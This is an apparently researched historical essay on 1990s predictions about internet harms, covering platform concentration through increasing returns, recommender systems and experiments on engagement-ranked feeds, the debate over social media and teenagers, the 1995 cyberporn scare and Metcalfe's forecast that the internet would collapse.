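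Someone who knew everybody's preferences could calculate the odds. If A's supporters preferred it by $11 instead of $5, B would need a lead of six before they would choose it, and A would win two times out of three. But nobody could be certain which technology would win, because that depends on who happens to arrive first.

Arthur contrasted this with diminishing returns, where growth makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources, in proportions an economist can predict. He also allowed for cases in between, where the benefit of having more users levels off and two technologies may be able to coexist. That could apply to a messaging service since, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson pointed out, people can keep up with only so many others.

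*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the published version. In both versions, Arthur notes that expectations can strengthen the effect, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it.

The model assumes that nobody owns A or B and nobody can set their prices. It therefore predicts that one technology will win, but not that one company will. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) gives the example of IBM's personal computer, which became the standard design, but IBM let other companies copy it and ended up with a small share of the profits. The internet, which no company owned, had also beaten the private online services by 1996. According to Cochetti, most experts had expected services such as AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy to keep growing alongside it. Someone who had read only Arthur's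 early work could have correctly picked the open internet as the winner and seen no reason to expect a giant company to be built on it.

By 1996 Arthur was explaining to managers that companies could create a lead on purpose. Netscape, for example, had given its browser away and won 70 percent of the market. Microsoft had moved its customers from its old operating system, DOS, to Windows, and was using cheap upgrades to move them on to its online service. Large companies also had an advantage in software because the first copy of Windows cost $50 million to produce and each later copy cost $3.

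He then applied the argument to services, many of which had stayed small because their customers lived nearby. Once banking moved online, he wrote, regional limits on demand would vanish, and consumer banking would become "a contest among a few large banking networks" unless regulators prevented it. He thought people should have foreseen a similar result when the United States deregulated its airlines. The number of large carriers had fallen from 15 in 1981 to about six. Arthur's banking forecast came close to predicting platform concentration, though he did not mention search engines or social networks.

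His work suggests a simple way to forecast whether a few companies will dominate a market. For any new service, a forecaster can ask whether users gain from each other's presence, whether an extra customer costs almost nothing to serve, whether people would find it hard to leave, and whether distance has so far protected small competitors. For a social network, the first three answers point strongly towards a few winners, while for a news site only the second and fourth do.

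### Links and visitors on the early web

In 1999, *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, by the Notre Dame physicists Barabási and Albert, reported how unequally links were distributed across 325,729 web pages. The pages averaged 5.46 links each, but a few had vastly more. The probability that a page had a given number of incoming links was roughly proportional to that number raised to the power −2.1, so pages with ten times as many links were about 126 times as rare.

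They could produce a similar pattern with two rules. The first is that the network keeps growing. The second, which they called preferential attachment, is that the probability of a new page linking to an existing page is proportional to the number of links that page already has. A page with 100 links is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as a page with 10. When they removed either rule, the simulation no longer settled into the pattern.

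In the preferential attachment model, the oldest pages have the most links. A page that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size has, on average, ten times as many links as one that has just arrived. But age is a poor guide to which companies became large. *Increasing Returns*, a page on Arthur's website, gives two examples of markets that one company can lock in: Google competing with Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook competing with Myspace. In both cases the winner started later. Preferential attachment explains why sizes are so unequal much better than it explains which companies end up large.

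Visits were very unequal too. Huberman, in *Patterns in the World Wide Web*, reports that the top 0.1 percent of sites received 32.36 percent of visits, and the top 1 percent received more than half. He and Lada Adamic also looked within two categories, to see whether the inequality arose because people found some kinds of site more interesting. Among 6,615 adult sites, the top 10 percent received 60 percent of the visits, and among American university sites, the top 5 percent received slightly more than 60 percent.

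But no site dominated either category. The most popular adult site had 1.4 percent of the visits, and the leading university site, Michigan's, had 2.81 percent. These figures are compatible with a web where a hundred or so sites are large and none gets a large share of the visits. They fit the case of simple proportion, in which a leader keeps its share, better than the runaway growth in the table above.

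In Maurer and Huberman's model (*Competitive Dynamics of Web Sites*, 2000), many sites thrive while competition between them is weak, but as competition gets stronger, the market suddenly tips into one where the winner takes all. The model gave a reason to doubt that competition would keep the web diverse.

### Sclove's Wal-Mart effect

Richard Sclove came to a similar conclusion by looking at roads. He ran the Loka Institute, a small Massachusetts research group on technology and democracy. In 1994 Al Gore was promoting an "information superhighway" modelled on the interstate highways that his father had championed in the Senate. *The Ghost in the Modem* (Sclove and Scheuer, 1994) accepted the comparison and looked at what the highways had done. When Congress approved them in 1956, only about half of American families had a car. Cities and suburbs were then rebuilt around the roads until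 people needed a car to shop or hold a job. Chain stores boomed while small shops declined, and Sclove and Scheuer argued that towns came to depend on distant corporate headquarters they couldn't control.

Sclove told *The New York Times* the same year, in a quotation preserved by Elon University, that cyberspace was "going to finish what Wal-Mart started" by putting more downtown shops out of business. He called this the "cybernetic Wal-Mart effect", a phrase that appears in an interview with him in the newsletter NETFUTURE (1996). In a much later interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Boing Boing's *In the early 1990s, this guy predicted how the Internet would turn*, Sclove said he coined the term in 1994 and had predicted that a few very large companies would come to dominate online commerce.

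Sclove's surviving quotations from 1994 are mostly about the fate of local shops. He was clearest about large companies in *Counter the Cybernetic Wal-Mart Effect* (Sclove, 2000), where he wrote that the economies of scale in attracting customers to a website would "overwhelmingly favor a few deep-pocketed, very un-local enterprises". This prediction was less daring by then, because Amazon had been in business for nearly five years.

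Sclove explained the mechanism with an example. A Wal-Mart opens outside a town, and half of the residents start doing a third of their shopping there. Downtown shops lose a sixth of their revenue, which is enough to close some of them. With fewer shops left downtown, more people drive to Wal-Mart, and eventually even those who preferred downtown have to go there. Everybody was still doing most of their shopping downtown when the decline began, so nobody chose this outcome. Arthur's model works the same way, except that Sclove's example follows the losing side of the competition.

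Sclove identified the harm precisely and explained its cause well. He had listed travel agents among the businesses at risk, although Cochetti, who was in a position to know, wrote that "no one foresaw" the near disappearance of travel agents and bookstores. Sclove's timing was less reliable. He cited a projection that annual online sales in the United States would pass $1.4 trillion by 2003, but online retail that year was only a small fraction of that. The projection probably included sales between businesses, but it still made the danger look closer than it was.

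### Search engines as gatekeepers

Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum noticed that search engines, which Cochetti's circle thought of as guides to a web of small sites, would have power of their own. In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), they argued that search engines systematically left out some sites and gave prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They feared that this would narrow what the web could offer and doubted that the market would correct it.

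Granka (2010), in *Politics of Search*, counts them among the first to anticipate specific problems with leaving search to the market. They were right about the harm, and they traced it to how a company decides what to show, which regulators could later examine. Their argument would hold even if a dozen search engines shared the market, so they were not predicting that one would dominate. But it makes dominance more worrying, because people can find a site that one search engine hides only if they use another. The warning reached some general readers as well as scholars, because The Wilson Quarterly summarized it at the time in *Searching Web Equality*.

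### Why people did not expect another Microsoft

Microsoft was already a famous case of lock-in in the 1990s. In 1980 it got the contract to supply the operating system, DOS, for IBM's personal computer. Computer professionals derided DOS, but many people had it, so software companies wrote programs for it, which led more people to buy it. By 1996, when Arthur wrote about companies, the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft had received huge publicity.

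Leaving a website was much easier than leaving an operating system, which was one reason to expect the web to be different. A program written for DOS would not run on a rival system without changes, but any browser could open any site, and switching to another search engine took seconds. Arthur's model, in which people choose once and keep what they chose, doesn't obviously apply to search. But he had also described "learning by using", in which a technology improves because more people use it. A search engine can improve its rankings by recording which results people click on, and one with more users has more data for doing so. A forecaster could have worked this out in 1996, but it was harder to see than why people stayed with DOS.

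Dominance also looked temporary. Arthur himself wrote that "lock-in is not forever", because it lasts only as long as a particular wave of technology. Prodigy was the first online service to reach the market, but by 1996 it was behind its rivals. *Will the Internet 'Wal-Mart' Wal-Mart?* (Bradner, 1999) suggested that the internet might do to Wal-Mart what Wal-Mart had done to small towns. On the early web, Google overtook Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook overtook Myspace, which seemed to confirm that dominance would not last. But replacing one dominant company with another does not make a market less concentrated.

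Some people saw the danger but thought it worth accepting. Arthur pointed out that a single standard saves everyone from dealing with incompatible products. He considered temporary dominance a fair reward for innovation, and thought high prices were rarely a major worry because a company that has won its market with low prices finds it hard to raise them. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, later argued that hostility to large technology companies would probably leave people worse off overall, though it granted that some of the complaints had merit.

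The argument from low prices is a good argument about consumers, and Sclove largely accepted it. He expected online shopping to give people a wider choice of goods, some of them cheaper. But he objected that the same people would lose local businesses and some of their say in local affairs, which cheaper goods don't make up for. The argument also doesn't address one of Arthur's worries, that a dominant product can hold back better ones. If DOS had the market to itself for ten years, other companies would have little reason to develop an alternative.

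### Who used the theory

Arthur's theory spread slowly at first. Four leading journals turned down the 1983 paper over six years. In the 1990s Silicon Valley took it up, and Arthur's website quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems and later head of Google, as saying "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." The magazine strategy+business told its readers that increasing returns governed the markets for operating systems and browsers. On the fourth test, the theory did reach people who could act, but they were executives, who took it as advice on how to win. The same reasoning that justified giving away a product to build a lead should have worried regulators.

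The policymakers were less likely to come across it. Cochetti recalled that businesses' practical concerns and a very few campaign groups drove the early rules, rather than scholars, law review articles or extensive hearings. Sclove's warning should have been harder to miss. *The Washington Post* printed the essay he wrote with Scheuer on May 29, 1994, and the next day someone forwarded it to a mailing list about the internet's commercialization, calling it "too unusual to ignore".

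In their essay, Sclove and Scheuer proposed a modest tax on electronic home shopping, with the revenue going to local community projects. But in the fall of 1999, the House of Representatives voted 423 to 1 for a worldwide ban on special or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. The critic Sara Baase objected that taxes like Sclove's were coercive and restricted the freedom of businesses and consumers. Sclove replied that people would lose a freedom either way, because without the tax those who preferred local shops would eventually have none to go to.

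Arthur's model suggests that 1994 was a good time for such a tax, because a small tax or subsidy can decide the outcome only before a market has tipped. But the tax would have fallen on all online sellers alike, so although it might have kept more downtown shops open, it would have done nothing to stop one online store from outgrowing the others.

Antitrust action, which Floridi had asked for in 1995, was a more direct remedy, but it was hard to time. Arthur thought regulating a market before it formed might not be feasible, yet his model implied that waiting would make the winner much harder to dislodge. He favored a good deal of restraint but proposed one firm rule: companies already dominant in a neighboring technology should get no head start in a new market, and all competitors should have open access to the relevant standards. A regulator could have applied that rule without knowing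 which company would win.

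## Recommender systems, whose effects were mostly missed and are still being measured

Once a few platforms had most of the audience, one company's decision about how to order posts could change what hundreds of millions of people read that day. Recommender systems are the software that carries out such decisions, choosing or ordering items for each user by predicting what that user will respond to. The people who built the first ones in the early 1990s were trying to help readers avoid bad articles.

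### From ratings to clicks

Usenet had more than 8,000 discussion groups by 1994, and almost everyone complained about how much they had to read to find anything good. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described software to help with this. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted how much other readers would like them, assuming that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again.

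This example is adapted from theirs. Ken and Lee have both read the same four articles. Ken gave them 1, 5, 2 and 4, while Lee gave them 4, 2, 5 and 1. Both average 3, but Lee tends to like what Ken dislikes, and the correlation between their scores is −0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. Meg's scores have risen and fallen exactly with Ken's, so her correlation with him is +1. Meg now gives a new article 5, two points above her average, and Lee gives it 2, one point below his. The software weights each difference by the correlation, so Lee's dislike counts in the article's favor. The result is (1 × 2 + −0.8 × −1) ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 1.56. The software adds this to Ken's average and predicts that he will give the article 4.56.

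This method relies on readers' judgments, but readers have little reason to supply them because, as Resnick and colleagues pointed out, anyone can wait for other people's ratings. Recording what people do takes no effort from them. GroupLens already logged how many seconds a reader spent on each article but did not use the figure. SIGIR's *Workshop on Recommender Systems*, a summary of a 1999 meeting of specialists in information retrieval, reports that a 1992 paper on inferring preferences from behavior "had a lot of skeptics". By 1999, online stores were basing recommendations on what customers had bought.

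Social networks later adopted engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. The platform estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of these ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. A user might well reply to an insulting post that they would rate 1 out of 5, so engagement ranking may put at the top a post that GroupLens would have put at the bottom.

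The weights a recommender system gives to different user actions matter a great deal. In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2018 it gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions in a change it called "Meaningful Social Interactions".

### How a small difference in clicks grows

Suppose a feed has equal numbers of calm and angry posts, and users click on 10 percent of the calm posts they see and 12 percent of the angry ones. The platform gives each post views in proportion to its click rate, so angry posts get 12 of every 22 views, or about 55 percent. If authors keep writing as before, that share will stay the same even if the platform re-ranks the feed every week.

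But suppose authors notice what gets read. Each week they write calm and angry posts in the same proportions as the previous week's views:

| Week | Angry share of posts | Angry share of views | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 55% | 59% | 11.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 71% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 84% | 86% | 11.7 |
| 20 | 97% | 97% | 11.9 |

By week 20 calm posts have almost disappeared, although users only slightly preferred the angry ones. The platform gets less than one extra click per 100 views compared with an unranked feed. If authors adapt more slowly, the same change takes longer. The change is smaller if some authors never adapt, or if readers tire of angry posts and click on them less. Both probably happen, so the example exaggerates how far calm posts would decline.

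Some authors do behave this way. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that, after the 2018 change, its social media team had increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80 percent. The researchers recorded this in a 2019 internal report, which *The Wall Street Journal* made public two years later.

Popularity-based rankings can also reinforce themselves without any new posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw ten news items about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one item and then said whether they would like or share it. The team measured three habits in 432 participants who saw the items in random order. People clicked on each item about 1.09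 times as often as the one below it, which makes the top item roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. They preferred items from their own political side. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed with every click. In one version, everybody saw the same list and only clicks counted. In the other, the left, center and right each had their own list, and a like or share added as much as 100 extra clicks. Left- and right-leaning users of the second version clicked on extreme items from their own side about 20 percent more often than those using the first, mostly in place of centrist news. More extreme users on the same side had pushed those items up the list, where moderates then found them. A bonus of 100 clicks is very large,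 and participants had to click on something, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for its strength on a real platform.

### What the builders and critics expected

Resnick and colleagues foresaw in 1994 that authors would respond to a recommender system, but they expected the response to improve Usenet. They reasoned that few people would read low-quality articles, so authors would have less incentive to post them. This is the same feedback loop as in the table, but it leads to better articles because it depends on readers' ratings, which later platforms replaced with clicks.

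They also asked whether the "global village" would "fracture into tribes" once people read only what similar readers liked. They thought some division was inevitable because nobody could keep up with all of Usenet, and that the important question was whether ideas could still pass between groups. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, a 2014 study, found no sign that personalized recommendations were fragmenting users.

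*Recommender Systems* (Resnick and Varian, 1997) popularized the term and defined such a system as one that takes in people's recommendations, combines them and directs them to suitable recipients. Resnick and Varian named three problems: free riding on other people's evaluations, concerns about privacy, and fraud. They expected content owners to produce "mountains of positive recommendations" for their own material and negative ones for their competitors', and fake hotel reviews are now a familiar example. All three problems concern the information that people put into the system, and Resnick and Varian did not list any harm to people who used it as intended.

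Brin and Page (1998), then graduate students at Stanford, introduced Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* and explained in an appendix why they distrusted search engines funded by advertising. The top result for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which it would not have needed if the results had been better.

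Brin and Page concluded that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", and that users would find the bias hard to detect. They wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics. They understood that a company's source of income affects what it shows people. The same reasoning predicts that a free social network will be biased towards whatever keeps people looking, because a longer visit has room for more advertisements. Brin and Page were writing about search, where a good result sends people away, and did not make this prediction.

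Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, came closest to describing the later feeds. In 1995 many technologists expected everyone to have a software agent like the one behind Nicholas Negroponte's "Daily Me". Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, called the idea "both wrong and evil". He made three practical objections:

- Advertising would become the art of controlling agents, by bribery, hacking or other means.
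- Agents would resemble one another more than people do, so they would become a new bottleneck for information.
- An agent would have a "cartoon model" of its user, show the user a cartoon version of the world, and take the user's response as confirmation.

His main objection was that people would defer to a supposedly intelligent program and limit themselves to tastes it could represent, which would make it look more intelligent than it was. Lanier's *My Problem with Agents* added that advertisers would learn what attracts agents, "like flowers wooing bees", while ordinary people who lacked this knowledge would become invisible. This is a good description of search engine optimization and of what many people now do to get noticed on YouTube.

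Lanier was wrong about the source of the danger. He believed that the illusion of an intelligent companion caused most of the harm, and that a similar program would be harmless if users understood and could edit what it did. A social media feed has no personality for users to defer to, and most of them probably don't think of it as an assistant. He also pictured agents that worked for the user and advertisers who tried to corrupt them from outside, but on the large platforms, the company that ran the recommender system also sold the advertising.

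None of these writers described a company testing versions of a feed on millions of people and keeping the one that held their attention longest. They also wrote little about emotions. Lanier worried about how people would see themselves, but not about anger, envy or compulsive use. The futurist Jamais Cascio later admitted that his profession had overlooked emotion too.

Researchers judged their systems in a way that made these effects easy to miss. Resnick and colleagues planned to test their software by deleting known ratings and measuring how accurately it predicted them. A system could predict every rating correctly and still make its users miserable. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016) later wrote that the field had settled on a "well-defined but narrow" problem.

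### Experiments on the feed

Outside researchers could not run large experiments on Facebook's feed until Meta allowed it during the 2020 US election. In the same project that included the experiment reducing posts from like-minded sources, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

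Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's permission. For ten days in 2024, their browser extension re-ordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down for some people and up for others. People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The difference was about two points on a 100-point scale.

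*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, which lets people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

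Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, crime and inflation.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points more likely to lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

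People who switched the algorithm off did not detectably change their views. Affective polarization did not move in either direction.

The gains have wide margins of error because only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed. The 4.7-point gain could be as small as 0.7 points or as large as 8.7. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues compared the posts in the two feeds and found that the algorithm modestly favored conservative content. It had a much larger effect on news, cutting posts from news organizations from 27 percent of the chronological feed to 11 percent of the algorithmic one.

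In the largest of these independent experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for better ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. They tested the five on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, with 9,386 people who used a browser extension for up to six months. One method moved up posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that members of both parties would probably value and the other with posts that contradicted party stereotypes. The last added stories from 95 credible news sources.

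On average, the five methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, enough to undo two and a half years of its recent growth in the United States. Only two methods had a statistically significant effect on their own. One added news, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones. The methods did not significantly change support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

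The platforms lost little of their users' time. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So X's existing feed wasn't the best available at holding attention, at least for these users. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with added news and posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these methods may have pushed out posts people valued.

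### Why switching on is not the reverse of switching off

One explanation accounts for much of the apparent inconsistency between these results. An algorithmic feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people then follow those accounts. If they later switch to a chronological feed, which shows posts from everyone they follow, they will still see posts from the accounts they discovered through the algorithm.

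Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for each step. By the end of the experiment, 11.7 percent of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Among participants who ran the team's browser extension, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

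Most participants in Meta's 2020 study had used algorithmic feeds for years, so a chronological feed would still have reflected what those feeds had led them to follow. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both changed which posts people saw, whether or not they followed whoever posted them, so past choices about whom to follow mattered less.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who choose a chronological feed may react to an algorithm differently than people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. No one has shown that the same process explains the result on Facebook, either.

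Sample size may explain some of the inconsistency. The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, so it could have missed an effect of 0.03, about the size Stray and colleagues found.

### The dispute over adolescents

The experiments on political feeds provide little evidence about whether social media harms teenagers. Stray and colleagues studied adults, and neither they nor Gauthier and colleagues found a significant effect on well-being. But American teenagers' mental health got much worse as social media spread. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major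 cause.

Some of the best evidence for Haidt's view comes from Facebook's early history. Starting in 2004, Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare students who had just gained access with those still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They thought this was most likely because students compared themselves unfavorably with others. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' well-being improved by a similar amount, 0.09 standard deviations.

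On the other side, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media use and could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge object that Orben and Przybylski's main figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They find a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily. Their criticism of the average is fair, but surveys of this kind still can't show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use it more.

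The college study avoids that problem, so a small average harm from social media seems more likely than none. The study is much weaker evidence that engagement ranking is harmful, because Facebook had no ranked feed in 2004 and 2005. If the students suffered from comparing themselves with their classmates, a chronological feed would not have protected them. The students were also older than the teenagers at the center of the debate, and an effect of that size would not explain most of the rise in sadness among girls.

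Courts have been considering the narrower question of whether a company's design harmed a particular person. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so lawyers for young plaintiffs have concentrated on features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had started using their services as a child. Both companies disputed the verdict. A jury can reasonably conclude that a product harmed one heavy user even if the product's average effect on teenagers is close to zero, so a verdict is not an estimate of that average.

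### What a trial before launch could have shown

Platforms already tested feed changes on random groups of users, so they could have measured more than clicks. Facebook showed this was possible in January 2012, when it hid some emotional posts from 689,003 people for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive ones. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry when the company published the study in 2014, because it had not asked participants for consent.

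A larger trial would have had a good chance of finding effects like those measured since. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison needs about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Few academics could recruit that many people, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users easily could.

The period before launch is also the best time to test an algorithm, because it has not yet influenced which accounts people follow. Twitter nearly ran the right trial in 2016, when it introduced its ranked feed but kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological one. In a study published in 2021, researchers used this group to show that the algorithm made right-wing politicians and news more prominent in what users saw in most of the countries examined. The study did not measure whether this changed users' beliefs.

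But a trial on 1 percent of users would have missed the change in authors' behavior, because an author whose readers are nearly all outside the trial has no reason to write differently. In the example of calm and angry posts, ranking would raise the angry share of views from 50 to 55 percent in such a trial, and the company might reasonably launch it. The trial would not show the rise to 97 percent once authors adapt. To detect that, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language community and track the effects for months. Even then, it would need to look separately at the most vulnerable users.

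### Who was warned

By the first of the five tests, the early writers did well on fake recommendations, loss of privacy and advertisers' influence. They missed compulsive use and political hostility, which none of them named as effects of ranking. Mitch Kapor's warning of "electronic narcotics" was about networks in general rather than ranking.

Brin and Page did best at identifying the cause, because they traced the bias to advertising. Lanier was right that a system which learns from people's responses can reinforce its picture of them, but he attributed most of the harm to the illusion of intelligence. None of them estimated the size of any harm, and researchers still disagree about how much recommender systems harm teenagers and politics, so the third test can't be applied with much confidence.

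The warnings reached people who could act. Pattie Maes, who worked on the music recommender Firefly at MIT, told Edge, an online magazine, that she and Lanier had already debated agents. Negroponte had also heard the argument and, according to Lanier, said that making it in public was "irresponsible". Brin and Page had written their own warning in an appendix. Google began selling search advertisements in 2000. It labeled them and separated them from the ordinary results, which dealt with part of the problem Brin and Page had described, but it did not become the transparent academic search engine they had called for.

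## Predicted internet harms that did not arrive

The people who built the first recommender systems warned of too few harms, but others in the 1990s warned of harms that did not arrive. A student reported that pornography filled the internet, a famous engineer predicted that the network would collapse within a year, and a team of psychologists linked going online to loneliness and depression. All three gave figures or dates, so their warnings are easier to check than most.

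### The "cyberporn" scare of 1995

In the summer of 1995, the *Georgetown Law Journal* published a study of online pornography by Marty Rimm, who had done the research as an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. *Time* got exclusive access and made the study its July 3 cover story, with a picture of a wide-eyed child at a keyboard. *Time* reported that Rimm's team had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips, and that 83.5 percent of the pictures in Usenet's image groups were pornographic.

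The 917,410 items came from adult bulletin boards, which were private services that customers dialed directly, as Rosenberg (1995) explained in *Talking Back to Time*. These boards were not part of the internet. The 83.5 percent described one part of Usenet, which people mostly used for text. But on June 26 Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet". He asked colleagues to give the study "serious consideration" and to support his bill (Congressional Record, 1995). Even some of the study's critics got the source of the 83.5 percent wrong. *Cyberporn study*, an article in the Columbia University magazine 21stC, attributed it to the bulletin boards.

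Readers could have calculated a better number from Time's *ONLINE EROTICA*, which reported that pornographic images made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.35 percent. Rimm preferred to count data rather than messages, because pictures take up far more space than text. The groups that carried pornographic images accounted for 22 percent of Usenet's data, or 2.5 percent of internet traffic. Rosenberg found that reasoning persuasive and the result "still a pretty modest number". Rimm had also examined 11,576 sites on the web, the part of the internet that children could use most easily, and found sexual images on nine.

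Within days, Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, professors at Vanderbilt University, posted a critique on the web titled *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995). They objected above all that Rimm had mostly sampled businesses that sold pornography, yet described his work as a study of the "information superhighway". Godwin, who fought the study on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared this to judging all printed matter by the adult bookstores in Times Square.

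Normal checks would have caught the problem, but the law journal did not use peer review. 21stC reports that Rimm's deal with the journal and *Time* kept everyone else from reading the study before publication. According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Hoffman still warned *Time*'s reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, in advance. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called the *Time* story the worst of his career by far. He had sensed the weakness while writing but was "too scared of losing my cover slot" to deal with it. *Time* acknowledged serious criticisms three weeks after the cover, and Grassley dropped Rimm from the witness list for a Senate hearing.

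The scare can't have done much to start the Communications Decency Act, though it is often blamed for the law, which made it a crime to send or display "indecent" material to minors online. Senator James Exon introduced the bill in February 1995, and the Senate approved it by 84 votes to 16 on June 14, before *Time*'s story appeared. Caruso (1998), in *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression*, wrote that the furor helped bring the law about, and the study may have helped the indecency provisions survive the negotiations between the Senate vote and President Clinton's signing of the law in February 1996.

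In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck those provisions down. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so their publishers could have obeyed the law only by keeping lawful material from adults as well. The law also overrode parents who were willing to let their children see some of that material.

Several of the concerns about children were sound, however. David Finkelhor and colleagues surveyed 1,501 Americans aged 10 to 17 and reported in 2000 that a quarter had come across unwanted sexual pictures online in the past year. About a fifth had received a sexual approach, many from other teenagers. In a 2022 Common Sense Media survey, 73 percent of teenagers had watched pornography online. Rimm had noticed that computers might one day produce sexual images of children without using a real child, and that this would weaken the legal case for banning them. The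 Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it struck down a ban on such images in 2002, and AI image generators have since made them easy to produce. In 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages.

Rimm and *Time* identified a real harm but were badly wrong about its size in 1995. Their warning quickly reached Congress, whose response did not survive in court.

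### Metcalfe's prediction that the internet would collapse

Bob Metcalfe, a columnist for the trade paper *InfoWorld*, had invented Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers within a building. In December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University has preserved several of his eleven reasons. He expected security breaches to drive businesses away, local telephone monopolies to keep access slow, and companies to fight over web standards. Without a cheap way to make tiny payments, he thought there would be little commerce online "except, maybe, but probably not, some advertising".

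His most serious argument was that the internet would run out of capacity. Customers paid a flat fee however much they used it, so heavier use brought providers no extra money for the additional lines that the traffic needed. He predicted that the network, which already suffered from overloads, would seize up.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko later estimated that traffic on the main US networks grew roughly 90-fold in two years, from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996. The network slowed down at times but carried the traffic. Metcalfe had not accounted for investors, who paid for new lines years before customers' fees could cover the cost. Many of them lost their money when telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000, so he was partly right about the business model, but other companies went on to use the cables.

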